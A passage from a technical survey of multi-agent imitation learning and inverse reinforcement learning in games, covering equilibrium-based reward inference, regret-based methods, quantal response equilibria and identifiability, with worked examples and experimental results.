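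Freihaut and colleagues compared the algorithms in a two-player race on a three-by-three grid, where the first to reach a corner gets 1 and the other gets −1. The Nash gap of cloning stayed constant as the data grew. The gap was smaller when the recordings came from a mixture of several equilibria, which covered more states, but more data still did not reduce it. With MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM, the gap shrank as the number of questions grew, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions.

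Bergerault and colleagues (2026) show that in general games a copier cannot efficiently compute a tight estimate of how exploitable a copy of the experts' policies with a given error might be, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are known. They also relax the requirement that the experts' policies be dominant, requiring only that a player's best response change gradually as the others' policies change. They argue that standard regularisation techniques encourage this.

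The bounds in the table grow with the number of states, so they are of little use in games with very many states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* extends the theory to linear Markov games, which use known features of states and actions instead of a separate table entry for each state. According to its survey of earlier work, most experiments with neural networks make strong assumptions or are limited to cooperative games.

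## Inferring rewards by assuming a particular equilibrium

Imitating the players requires only their policies, but inferring their rewards also requires choosing among the many reward functions that fit those policies. Most game-theoretic methods assume a solution concept, write its no-deviation conditions as constraints on the unknown rewards, and add a criterion for choosing one of the reward functions that satisfy them.

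### The recipe in a two-by-two game

In the heads-or-tails game between Row and Column, suppose the observer knows that the game is zero-sum but does not know Row's payoffs.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | a | b |
| **Row plays tails** | c | d |

The observer sees each player choose heads a third of the time and assumes a Nash equilibrium. A player who randomises must be indifferent between the two actions, which gives one equation per player:

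a/3 + 2b/3 = c/3 + 2d/3 (Row)
a/3 + 2c/3 = b/3 + 2d/3 (Column)

If a player always took the same action, the equation would become an inequality, because the unused action only has to be no better than the one played. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = c, and substituting back gives a − b = 2(d − b). The true payoffs of 3, −1, −1 and 1 satisfy both equations. The observer correctly learns that matching on heads matters twice as much to Row as matching on tails, whereas an observer using maximum entropy IRL concluded that Row disliked heads.

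The equations don't determine the level or scale of the payoffs, or even which player wants to match. If d − b is negative, Row wants to avoid a match and Column wants one, but each still plays heads a third of the time.

The selection criterion has to settle this, for example by choosing the payoffs closest to an initial guess among those that satisfy the constraints. If the observer guesses that Row gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the closest solution is about 1.18 for matching on heads, 0.64 for matching on tails and 0.09 for a mismatch. The constraints correct the ratio between the gains from matching on heads and on tails, but the scale comes from the guess. An observer who starts from the opposite guess, with 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, concludes that Row wants to avoid matches, and the data don't contradict this.

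Without the zero-sum assumption, Column would have four unknown payoffs of its own, and the same two equations would have to constrain eight numbers.

### Zero-sum Markov games

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, extended the recipe to games with many states. Their observer knows the transition probabilities and both players' complete policies. Let Q(s, i, j) be player 1's Q-value when player 1 takes action i and player 2 takes action j. The players follow minimax policies exactly when, in every state s,

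Σᵢ π₁(i | s) Q(s, i, j) ≥ V(s) for every action j of player 2
Σⱼ π₂(j | s) Q(s, i, j) ≤ V(s) for every action i of player 1

Player 2 cannot push player 1's payoff below V(s), and player 1 cannot raise it above V(s). Q and V both depend on the unknown rewards, but the known policies determine how often play reaches each state, so both are sums of rewards with known weights. The constraints are therefore linear in the rewards, even though the game may never end.

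The zero-sum assumption also makes a Bayesian estimate easier to define. A general-sum game can have equilibria with different values, so the probability of the observed play depends on how the players choose among them. In a zero-sum game, all minimax policies have the same value. Lin and colleagues also assume that each reward function of interest has only one pair of minimax policies. The observed play then has probability 1 under rewards that make it minimax and 0 under all others, so the best estimate is the reward function with the highest prior probability among those that make the play minimax.

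They measure plausibility with a Gaussian prior. Its mean μ is the observer's guess at each reward, and its covariance matrix Σ records which rewards the observer expects to rise and fall together. The estimate is the list of rewards r that minimises

½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to the constraints. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. If Σ treats all rewards as unrelated and equally uncertain, the rule is the nearest-solution rule from the two-by-two game.

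The researchers tested the method on simulated football, using Littman's four-by-five grid but adding an option to shoot, with a chance of scoring that depends on where the shooter stands. When the players collide, the ball changes hands with probability 0.6. The game has 800 states. The task was to infer where the goals were and how likely each shot was to succeed from the players' minimax policies.

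They tried three guesses about the rewards. The vaguest was just that having the ball is good. A better one placed each goal somewhere along the correct end of the pitch, and the best placed it on the correct squares. They combined each guess with each of two covariance matrices. One treated all rewards as unrelated. The other encoded two facts about the game: a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position, and in any given state all actions other than shooting earn the same reward.

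To test whether the estimates were good enough to use, they had a player who relied on the inferred rewards face one who knew the true rewards. They also lowered the chance of losing the ball in a collision to 0.4, so that copying the old policies would not be enough.

| Guess about rewards | Structure given? | Error in shot probabilities | Share of decided games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Having the ball is good** | No | 0.454 | 0% |
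| **Having the ball is good** | Yes | 0.067 | 49.6% |
| **Goal is at this end** | No | 0.217 | 37.6% |
| **Goal is at this end** | Yes | 0.039 | 49.7% |
| **Goal is on these squares** | No | 0.206 | 37.6% |
| **Goal is on these squares** | Yes | 0.026 | 49.2% |

Knowing the structure mattered much more than having a good guess. When the observer knew the structure, even the vaguest guess produced a player who won about half its games, the best one can expect against an equally skilled opponent. Without the structure, the same guess produced a player who never won, while a player moving at random won 23% of games. The observer knew both policies perfectly in every case, so these differences come entirely from the prior.

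Some rewards were hard to infer because the players never acted on them. If the ball changes hands in only a fifth of collisions, a player can carry it to the goal with a probability of at least 0.41, so it never shoots from distant squares where the chance of scoring is 0.3 or 0.1. The observer learns only that those shots were worse than running with the ball.

In a separate comparison, Lin and colleagues gave one player rewards inferred by one-agent IRL and the other rewards inferred by the game-theoretic method, using the same type of prior for both. Each player then computed minimax policies for its own rewards. With the structure given, the player with the game-theoretic rewards won every decided game under the vaguest and the best guesses. Under the middle guess it won between 62% and 77%, depending on how often collisions cost a player the ball. The advantage is clear, but the conditions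 favoured the game-theoretic method, which correctly assumed that the observed players followed minimax policies. The one-agent rewards also had their usual weakness of depending on how the old opponent behaved.

### Five assumptions for general-sum games

In general-sum games, assuming only that the players are at an equilibrium is no longer precise enough. Lin and colleagues developed methods for two-player games under five narrower assumptions. Each assumption is a condition that must hold in every state, with Q-values taking the place of payoffs.

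| Assumption | What it requires of the observed play | How the method picks rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative strategy** | The highest total payoff of any joint action | Gaussian prior |
| **Adversarial equilibrium** | Nash, and neither player is hurt if the other deviates | Gaussian prior |
| **Coordination equilibrium** | Nash, and both players get their best possible payoff | Gaussian prior |
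| **Utilitarian correlated equilibrium** | The highest total payoff of any correlated equilibrium | Linear program |
| **Utilitarian Nash equilibrium** | The highest total payoff of any Nash equilibrium | Linear program |

The first three reduce to linear constraints on the rewards, so the method for zero-sum games works almost unchanged. But the constraints for a cooperative strategy involve only the sum of the two players' rewards, so the prior alone determines how the inferred rewards are split between them.

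For the last two assumptions, linear constraints can ensure that the observed play is an equilibrium, but not that it is the best one. That would require comparing it with equilibria the observer has not seen and cannot list without knowing the rewards. Lin and colleagues use a substitute. Let V(s) be the players' total value under the observed play, and let y(s) be the most they could reach together by changing their joint action once and then returning to the observed play. If y(s) is close to V(s), there is little room for a better equilibrium. The linear program therefore maximises

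Σₛ [ V(s) − λ( y(s) − V(s) ) ] − (a penalty for non-zero rewards),

where λ sets the weight on closing the gap. The first term is necessary because the zero reward function has no gap at all. The program does not check that the observed play is in fact the best equilibrium of the rewards it finds.

Lin and colleagues state that cooperative strategies and both utilitarian equilibria always exist and are unique, and that the other two are unique where they exist. The uniqueness holds for the total payoff, but not always for the strategies. In Chicken, the two equilibria in which one driver swerves both have a total payoff of 0, the highest of any equilibrium, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. An observer who knows that the drivers play a utilitarian Nash equilibrium therefore still can't predict who will swerve.

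The researchers tested four of the methods on two small grid games in which two players walk to their goals and receive a reward of 1 on arrival. For each equilibrium assumption, they computed the players' policies with a learning algorithm that makes the same assumption. They then inferred the rewards with three methods: the one built for that assumption, one-agent IRL, and a 2012 method by Reddy and colleagues that always assumes Nash equilibrium and handles one player at a time. The table gives the errors in the first game, after rescaling the inferred rewards to run from 0 to 1. The second game gave similar results.

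| How the players really played | Matching method | One-agent IRL | Player-by-player Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative strategy** | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| **Coordination equilibrium** | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| **Utilitarian correlated equilibrium** | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| **Utilitarian Nash equilibrium** | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

The method that assumes a Nash equilibrium (last column) did no better in the bottom row, where the players were at one, than in the other rows. So much of its error must come from something other than a wrong equilibrium assumption, probably its wide-margin rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

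Lin and colleagues attribute the matching methods' very small errors partly to strong prior information about the game and tuning of the penalty terms, and partly to the policies being exactly the assumed equilibrium. When they replaced the policies in one of the first game's 72 states with random play, the Nash method's error rose from 0 to 0.052. With 15 such states, it was 0.117, more than the player-by-player method's error with complete information.

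This is a practical concern because an observer needs many visits to each state to estimate the probabilities in a mixed policy, but only one visit to each state to identify a deterministic policy.

### Limiting regret instead of requiring equilibrium

Real players make mistakes, and there may be no sensible rewards under which their behaviour is exactly an equilibrium. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) addresses this by using the players' own regret as the standard. The method covers one-shot games in which each player's payoff is a sum of known features of the outcome, such as travel time and tolls, multiplied by unknown weights w.

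As before, the regret of a distribution over joint actions is the most that any player expects to gain from a deviation, such as taking the back road when told to take the motorway. The observer does not know w, so Waugh and colleagues look for a prediction σ̂ that has no more regret than the observed play σ under any weights at all:

Regret(σ̂, w) ≤ Regret(σ, w) for every w

They call this strong rationality. Players who made costly mistakes are allowed to make equally costly ones in the prediction.

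The condition must hold for infinitely many weights, but Waugh and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. Each deviation has a list of how much it would change the expected amount of each feature. The prediction is strongly rational exactly when every deviation's list under the predicted play is a weighted average of the lists under the observed play.

Many distributions usually pass this test. As in one-agent maximum entropy IRL, the method takes the most random of them, which has the form

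P(a) = exp( −Σ_f regret_f(a) ) / Z

Here regret_f(a) is what a player would gain from deviation f at joint action a, under the fitted weights. The method assigns lower probability to joint actions that players would want to change. Each deviation gets its own weights, which Waugh and colleagues interpret as utilities, so the result is less direct than a single reward function for each player. The method can also predict play in a new game with the same features, if players who have low regret in the old game also have low regret in the new one.

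Limiting regret does not force the prediction to resemble the data. Suppose two drivers always keep left, and the only feature is whether they pass on the same side. If both picked a side at random, neither could gain by deviating, because the other would be equally likely to be on either side. Random choice therefore has zero regret under any weight, and it is the most random distribution possible, so the method predicts it. This means predicting that the drivers fail to pass on the same side half the time, although they never failed to in the data. An extra feature for driving on the left could prevent this, but the observer would have to think of including it.

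### Why explaining an equilibrium is easier than finding one

*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) proves that inferring payoffs from a known equilibrium is easier than computing a Nash equilibrium, which is hard even with two players. The equilibrium conditions multiply the probabilities of different players' actions by one another and by the payoffs. Someone looking for an equilibrium doesn't know the probabilities, so the conditions contain products of unknowns. If an observer already knows the probabilities, only the payoffs are unknown, and the conditions are linear in them.

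The remaining obstacle is the size of the payoff table. A game with 20 players and two actions each has more than a million joint actions, and a general table needs a payoff for each player at each one. Most games that people study have more structure. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. If everyone has three neighbours, 16 numbers per player are enough. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to build the constraints for such games without listing all the joint actions, so a linear program can find suitable payoffs in polynomial time. The result covers both correlated and Nash equilibria, and also applies to congestion games, in which players compete for resources such as roads.

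Requiring each player's payoff parameters to add up to 1 excludes the zero reward function. In graphical games, a constant payoff still meets this requirement, so the observer needs a further criterion to exclude it. An observer who has seen the same players in several games can combine the constraints from all of them, for example by watching the same drivers on days when different roads were closed.

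All this assumes that the observer knows the network of who influences whom in each game. If the observer has to choose each game's network from a list of candidates, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve every instance unless P equals NP. With ten candidates for each of 20 games, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations.

For games with continuous actions or many states, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, replaced the list of constraints with a contest. Let x be the observed joint policy, θ the unknown parameters of the payoffs uᵢ, and yᵢ a deviation by player i. They solve

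min over θ of max over y of Σᵢ [ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ; θ) − uᵢ(x; θ) ]

For any given θ, the maximum is the sum of the players' possible gains from deviating, whereas the Nash gap is the largest of those gains. The algorithm alternates between small changes to y that make deviating more profitable and small changes to θ that make it less profitable.

In a one-shot game, inferring rewards this way requires a function that returns every player's payoff for any strategies and parameters, along with its gradient, which measures how a small change in either would affect the payoff. In a Markov game, it requires a simulator that can play out any policies and return the rewards, the transition probabilities and their gradients. Someone observing real firms would have to build such a simulator, so they would need to know the rules of the game and the general form of the payoffs.

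If each player's gain from deviating is a convex function of the parameters, and some technical conditions hold, the algorithm finds parameters under which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. It needs on the order of 1/ε² steps in one-shot games. For Markov games, the bound is on the order of 1/ε¹⁰, multiplied by a coefficient that is large when some states that matter at equilibrium are unlikely starting points. With ε at 0.1 and ignoring coefficients, the bounds are 100 steps for one-shot games and 10 billion for Markov games, so the Markov bound is polynomial but far from practical as a guarantee.

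Parameters that fit the observed play may not be the true ones. According to Goktas and colleagues, identifying the true parameters would require a one-to-one match between parameters and equilibria. They tested their algorithm on several kinds of market, with 500 simulated instances of each. In one kind, buyers had fixed budgets, and the value of each good to a buyer did not depend on the other goods they bought. When the algorithm was given the buyers' valuations, it recovered their budgets every time. When it had to infer both, it recovered the true parameters in only 12% of cases, even though the buyers and sellers could gain only 0.012 on average by deviating from the observed play. In a similar market with a different form of payoff and a unique equilibrium, it recovered both in 99.6% of cases.

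Often an observer has only samples of play, not the policies. For this case, Goktas and colleagues search jointly for parameters and for policies that reproduce the samples and are an equilibrium of the game with those parameters. This brings back the hard problem of computing an equilibrium, and they guarantee only that the search reaches a point that small changes cannot improve. In a test on hourly electricity prices in Spain, the model's mean squared error was half that of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. The test measured price predictions, and there was no way to check whether the inferred consumer preferences were right.

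*Inverse Game Theory* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for choosing among the solutions in games with many players. It selects a solution by its position within the set of those that fit, using a central point called the incentre.

### What a wrong solution concept does to the rewards

Every method so far takes the solution concept as given, except Waugh and colleagues', which partly relaxes this assumption. Lin and colleagues claim that behaviour cannot reveal the solution concept. This is true if any reward function is allowed and the players choose independently, because when all rewards are zero, any such behaviour satisfies the conditions for all five of their general-sum concepts.

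Joint behaviour can sometimes rule out an equilibrium concept, however. In the Chicken example, the traffic light tells one driver to go straight and the other to swerve, and each driver is told to go straight half the time. Suppose an observer knows every payoff except the one for a crash, x, and records only how often each driver goes straight. If the observer assumes a Nash equilibrium, each driver must be indifferent between swerving, which has an expected payoff of −0.5, and going straight, which has an expected payoff of (1 + x)/2. The observer then infers that x = −2, when the true payoff is −10, because they mistake the drivers' coordination for a willingness to take risks.

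A record of both drivers' actions in each encounter would have revealed the mistake. Two drivers who independently went straight half the time would crash in a quarter of their encounters, and these two never crash. The observer could then assume a correlated equilibrium instead. A driver told to swerve obeys only if x is at most −1, so the observer would learn a correct upper limit on x but not its exact value.

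Correlated equilibrium is the safer assumption in one-shot games whenever the observer can see joint actions. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so this assumption never excludes the true rewards of players at a Nash equilibrium. When players randomise independently, the two assumptions impose the same conditions on the rewards, so assuming correlated equilibrium loses no precision. For example, if the drivers went straight independently with probability 0.1, both assumptions would give x = −10.

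Lin and colleagues tested a similar substitution in their football game. The players followed minimax policies of a zero-sum game, but the observer assumed only an adversarial equilibrium, which includes minimax play as a special case. With the structure given and the middle guess about the rewards, a player using the inferred rewards won 24.9% of games against one who knew the true rewards, lost 24.9% and drew the rest. Dropping the zero-sum assumption did little harm in that setting, but with the vaguest guess and no structure, a player using rewards inferred by the same method never won.

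A weaker equilibrium concept does not help when the players are not at any equilibrium. Suppose two fishing fleets share a lake, and each either limits its catch or fishes freely. With the payoffs in the first column of the table below, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each fleet does better by fishing freely whatever the other does, but both do better if both limit their catch than if both fish freely.

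Suppose two observers happen to start with the right guess about the payoffs, and both use the nearest-solution rule. One sees both fleets limit their catch under a binding treaty, but doesn't know about the treaty and assumes a Nash equilibrium. The other sees both fleets fish freely without a treaty, and assumes they are cooperating to maximise their total payoff.

| Outcome | True payoffs | Sees limits, assumes Nash | Sees free fishing, assumes cooperation |
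|---|---|---|---|
| **Both limit their catch** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 2.25, 2.25 |
| **1 limits, 2 fishes freely** | 0, 5 | 0, 4 | −0.25, 4.75 |
| **1 fishes freely, 2 limits** | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 4.75, −0.25 |
| **Both fish freely** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2.25, 2.25 |

Both observers started with correct beliefs, but the constraints made those beliefs wrong. Each fleet could gain 2 by breaking the limits, but the first observer now believes that neither could gain, and would expect the fleets to keep to the limits if the treaty lapsed. The second believes that a treaty would achieve nothing because the fleets do equally well with and without limits, when it would actually triple both payoffs.

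Neither observer would get any warning, since in each case some rewards satisfy the constraints perfectly. A contradiction can appear only if the observer restricts the rewards in advance or requires the same rewards to explain several games. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that experimenters use their method this way, to check whether any payoffs of the assumed form are consistent with the data. But seeing the fleets both with and without the treaty would not be enough to correct the first observer. Under the payoffs in the second column of the table, limiting the catch and fishing freely are both Nash equilibria, so the observer could conclude that the fleets had moved from one to the other.

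## Using noisy choices to identify rewards

Maximum entropy IRL can infer how strongly an agent prefers one action to another because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. An observer can do the same in a game by assuming a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which every player chooses noisily and responds to the others' noisy choices.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Write uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) for player i's average payoff from action a when the others follow π₋ᵢ. In the standard version of QRE, every player i chooses each action a with probability

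πᵢ(a) = exp( uᵢ(a, π₋ᵢ) / α ) / Σₐ′ exp( uᵢ(a′, π₋ᵢ) / α )

As before, α is the noise level. When α is near zero, the players' policies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The formula has to hold for all players at once, because each player's policy affects the others' payoffs.

In the heads-or-tails game, Row gets 3 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 for a mismatch, and Column gets the negative of Row's payoff. At the Nash equilibrium, both play heads a third of the time. At the QRE with α = 1, Row plays heads 46.6% of the time and Column 31.1%. An observer who knows α can take logarithms of Row's frequencies:

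u(heads) − u(tails) = α log(0.466 / 0.534) ≈ −0.14

Heads earns Row 0.14 less than tails against Column's actual play. Maximum entropy IRL applied to Row alone gives the same number, and this time its assumption about noise is correct. But the difference holds only while Column plays this way. If Column began to play heads every time, Row would play heads 98% of the time. An observer who treated −0.14 as a fixed preference would still predict that Row plays heads 46.6% of the time.

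To recover the payoffs themselves, the observer also needs Column's choices. Suppose they know that the game is zero-sum and that both kinds of mismatch pay Row the same. Let x be what Row gains from matching on heads rather than mismatching, and y the same for tails. The two players' frequencies then give

0.311x − 0.689y = −0.136 (Row)
0.466x − 0.534y = 0.797 (Column)

Apart from rounding, the only solution is x = 4 and y = 2, which are the true values. At the Nash equilibrium, both equations would reduce to x = 2y, which doesn't determine the scale of x and y or even which player wants to match.

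Very small amounts of noise help less in practice. With α at 0.1, Row plays heads 34.6% of the time and Column 32.3%, so the two equations are almost the same. If the observer's estimate of Row's frequency is one percentage point too low, they infer that x is 7.4. With α at 1, the same mistake leads them to infer that x is 4.4.

### When the equilibrium is unique

A zero-sum game has only one QRE at any positive noise level, but a general-sum game can have several when the noise is low. Freihaut and Ramponi recommend QRE partly because they believe a game has only one, so the observer would not need to work out which equilibrium the players chose. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, also state that the QRE is unique in general-sum games.

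For the zero-sum case, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, write the QRE as the solution of

max over μ of min over ν of [ u(μ, ν) + α H(μ) − α H(ν) ]

Here μ and ν are the two players' policies, u is player 1's average payoff, and H is entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. The entropy terms give each player exactly one best policy against any opponent. The solution is therefore unique, because two different solutions would give some player two best policies against the same opponent.

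For a general-sum counterexample, take two drivers who each get 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 otherwise. At any QRE of this game, both keep left with the same probability p, where

log( p / (1 − p) ) = (2p − 1) / α

It is always a solution for both drivers to choose sides at random, with p = 1/2. When the noise level α is below 1/2, there are two more solutions. At α = 0.25, each driver keeps left 98% of the time in one and keeps right 98% of the time in the other. More noise makes each driver respond less to the other, and once α reaches 1/2, random choice is the only solution. Since a one-shot game is a special case of a Markov game, solutions to general-sum Markov games aren't always unique either.

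An observer can still infer rewards from policies, because the equations hold at every QRE. The problem arises when new players trained on the inferred rewards settle on a different equilibrium. It also affects methods that compute a QRE for each candidate reward function and compare it with the data.

### What noisy policies reveal in a Markov game

In an entropy-regularised Markov game, each player receives a bonus for unpredictability on top of its rewards. Player i's value function becomes

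Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) − α log πᵢ(aᵢₜ | sₜ) ) ], starting from s₀ = s

where aₜ is the joint action at step t and aᵢₜ is player i's part of it. The Q-function adds up current and future rewards as usual:

Qᵢ(s, a) = R‍ᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

The QRE formula then applies in every state, with the average of Qᵢ over the others' actions in place of uᵢ. Freihaut and Ramponi take logarithms and rearrange to get

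Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = α log πᵢ(aᵢ | s) + Vᵢ(s) − γ Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) Vᵢ(s′)

The left side is the player's average reward for its own action, given how the others behave. Pᵢ is the transition function of the induced MDP. The observer knows the policies and transitions but not Vᵢ, and any choice of Vᵢ gives rewards that fit those policies.

In a game with ten states and two players who have four actions each, each player has 160 unknown rewards. For each player, the formula gives 40 equations but adds ten unknown values, one per state. Knowing both policies exactly therefore still leaves 130 of each player's unknowns undetermined.

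Most of this freedom is in how the reward varies with the opponent's action, since only the reward's average over those actions enters the equations. The rest comes from Vᵢ. Suppose a player receives a bonus each time it enters a certain room and loses the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. None of its decisions change, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether the bonus exists.

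Noisy play is still more informative than a deterministic equilibrium, which gives only inequalities. For example, the equations from noisy play rule out the exact ties that caused the Stag Hunt failure. In Freihaut and Ramponi's simulations of the left–right game, the inferred rewards correlated more closely with the true ones when the observed players were noisy.

### Watching a player against two opponents

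With a single agent, an observer can determine the unknown values by watching the agent in a second environment with different transition probabilities. In a game, a new opponent can serve the same purpose because it changes the transition probabilities the agent faces.

Suppose the observer sees a player respond noisily to two opponents, and that each of the player's actions has the same average reward against both. Setting the two expressions for this average equal gives one equation for every state and action. The unknowns are the player's values against each opponent. Let P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities when the player takes action a against the first and second opponent, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the discount factors. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the average rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix that stacks the blocks

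[ I − γ₁P₁ₐ , I − γ₂P₂ₐ ]

for all actions a has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations. With ten states there are 20 unknown values and 40 equations, of which 19 must be independent. No amount of data can supply a twentieth, because adding a constant to every reward shifts the values without changing behaviour.

The requirement of equal average rewards is hard to meet when a player's reward depends directly on what the opponent does, because a change of opponent usually changes the average. At the QRE, for example, heads gives Row an average reward of 0.24, but it would give 3 against a Column who always played heads. The theorem suits players who care only about their own actions and the state, such as a robot whose opponent can get in its way but can't otherwise affect its reward. For such a player, the average reward is the reward itself, so the observer learns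 all of it, up to the constant.

Freihaut and Ramponi also consider linearly separable rewards, which are the sum of a part that depends on the player's own action and a part that depends on the opponent's:

R₁(s, a, b) = A(s, a) + B(s, b)

If the opponent behaves the same way in two environments with different transitions, the rank condition is again 2|S| − 1. The data then determine A(s, a) plus the average of B in that state, up to a constant. The observer therefore learns exactly how much more immediate reward one action brings than another. This difference is the same against every opponent.

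If the opponent behaves differently in the two environments, they set B to zero for one of the opponent's actions and require a rank of |S|(|B| + 1) − 1, where |B| is the number of actions the opponent has. No data can meet this condition if the opponent has two or more actions. B affects the player's behaviour only through its average in each state, so data from two opponents can identify at most the difference between their averages, and only up to a constant. Identifying the individual entries of B requires more opponents or more assumptions.

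Separability also rules out much of the strategic interaction in games. In a one-shot game with separable rewards, the best action is the same whatever the opponent does. This isn't true of Chicken or the heads-or-tails game. In a separable Markov game, the players affect each other's decisions only by changing which states come next.

### The cost of rare actions

Freihaut and Ramponi bound the number of samples an observer needs to estimate the feasible rewards of noisy players. The result again assumes a simulator, and it is the bound for deterministic equilibria multiplied by 1/Δ⁴:

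γ² R_max² |S| M / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴)

Δ is a lower limit on how often either player takes each action in each state. The error ε also has a different meaning here. It measures how much a player could gain by deviating when its payoff includes the bonus for randomness.

Estimating the rewards of rare actions takes many observations because the rewards depend on the logarithms of the actions' probabilities. If an observer records an action twice in a thousand rounds when its true probability is one in a thousand, the inferred reward is off by α log 2. If the action never appears, the logarithm of its estimated probability is minus infinity.

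A player with two actions whose Q-values differ by 1 picks the worse one with probability 12% when α is 0.5 and 1.8% when α is 0.25. Halving α therefore raises 1/Δ⁴ from about 5,000 to almost 10 million. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why nearly optimal players can be hard to learn from.

Noise also helps with imitation, because noisy players eventually visit every state that some sequence of joint actions can reach. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that this satisfies the coverage requirement for imitation. But a state that takes ten unlikely actions in a row to reach may not appear in any realistic set of recordings.

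### MA-AIRL and MAMQL

In 2019 Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon extended maximum entropy IRL to Markov games with MA-AIRL, which uses neural networks instead of tables. It assumes an equilibrium related to QRE, in which players take turns revising their actions. Each player responds noisily to the others' current actions rather than to their policies, and the equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. With α at 0.25, the two drivers would both be on the left 49% of the time, both on the right 49% of the time, and on different sides 2% of the time. The equilibrium is unique at every positive noise level, but drivers who choose independently can't produce this distribution.

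MA-AIRL trains two networks for each player. One generates actions, and the other, the discriminator, estimates whether an action came from the expert. The discriminator's estimate has the form

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + πᵢ(aᵢ | s) ), with f = g(s, a) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The generator learns to fool the discriminator, and the observer takes g as the inferred reward. The h terms are meant to absorb bonuses that a player gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it, so that these bonuses don't end up in g.

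Training two networks against each other is often unstable. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja et al., 2025) avoids this with a method called MAMQL. For each player, MAMQL learns a Q-function that depends only on the state and that player's own action, averaging over the other players' actions. The QRE formula turns this function into a policy, so no separate policy network is needed. MAMQL fits the Q-function directly to the expert data, using an objective from IQ-Learn, a single-agent method. The Q-function then gives the player's average reward for each action, and another network is trained to match those averages with a joint reward function.

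Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated games: collecting gems on a grid, cooking together in a small kitchen, and driving four cars through a crossing. They report that it beat earlier multi-agent methods in average reward, data efficiency and reward recovery, often by a factor of two to five or more. But like any other method, it has too few equations to determine the rewards. The ten-state example has only 40 averages for 160 joint rewards, so the network's design and the penalty on its outputs determine what the averages leave open.

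### Zero-sum games and an unknown noise level

If the players of a one-shot zero-sum game have m and n actions, QRE gives m + n − 2 equations. For a 10-by-10 game, that is 18 equations, too few to determine the 100 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, and prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when d of the equations are independent. In the heads-or-tails example, x and y are the two weights, and the equations are independent because Row and Column play heads at different rates.

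The method counts how often each player takes each action, puts these frequencies into the equations and solves for the weights by least squares. The error in the estimated payoffs falls in proportion to 1/√N for N observations. If too few equations are independent, the method returns a set of possible weights instead. In one such simulation, the predicted play converged to the true play even though the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs.

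Liao and colleagues extend the method to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. The rewards at a given step are unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one. In a simulated game with four states and six steps, they increased the data from 10,000 to 100,000 samples. The error in predicted play fell from 0.0071 to 0.0024, almost as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, but the error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44. Predicting play well is therefore weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right, even when the model of behaviour is correct.

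All these methods require a known α because, as in one-agent problems, behaviour depends only on the ratio of payoffs to α, so careful players with small stakes behave just like careless players with large ones. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) addresses this problem in zero-sum games. Its method, Blind-IGT, first estimates the ratio of the weights to α, then separates the two by assuming that the length of the weight vector is known.

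In simulated games where the true noise level was 2 and the weight vector had length 1, Blind-IGT had an average error of 0.12. Liao and colleagues' earlier method had an error of 0.14 when given the correct noise level, but errors of 0.50 and 1.04 when given noise levels of 1 and 4. Halving or doubling the correct weights would produce errors of 0.5 and 1, so the wrong noise level affected little except the scale of the weights.

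Blind-IGT gets the scale right because it is given the length of the weight vector, which is as hard to observe as the noise level. If the assumed length is ten times too large, the estimated noise level and weights are too. Virk and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the relative sizes of the weights are still accurate when this happens. An observer who needs only the relative sizes doesn't need to know the length or the noise level. To get the absolute scale, they need outside information, such as the amount of money at stake in one outcome.

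### Separating altruism from self-interest

A chef who stands in front of the cooking pot may like the spot, or may want to stop a colleague from cooking. Watching the chef work with someone who cares only about delivering meals could help to distinguish the two motives, because a spiteful chef would now have more reason to block the serving counter. Villin and Dimitrakakis turn this idea into an identification theorem. In a group of n players, they assume that player i's reward is

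Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ / (n − 1) · Σₖ≠ᵢ rₖ(s, aₖ)

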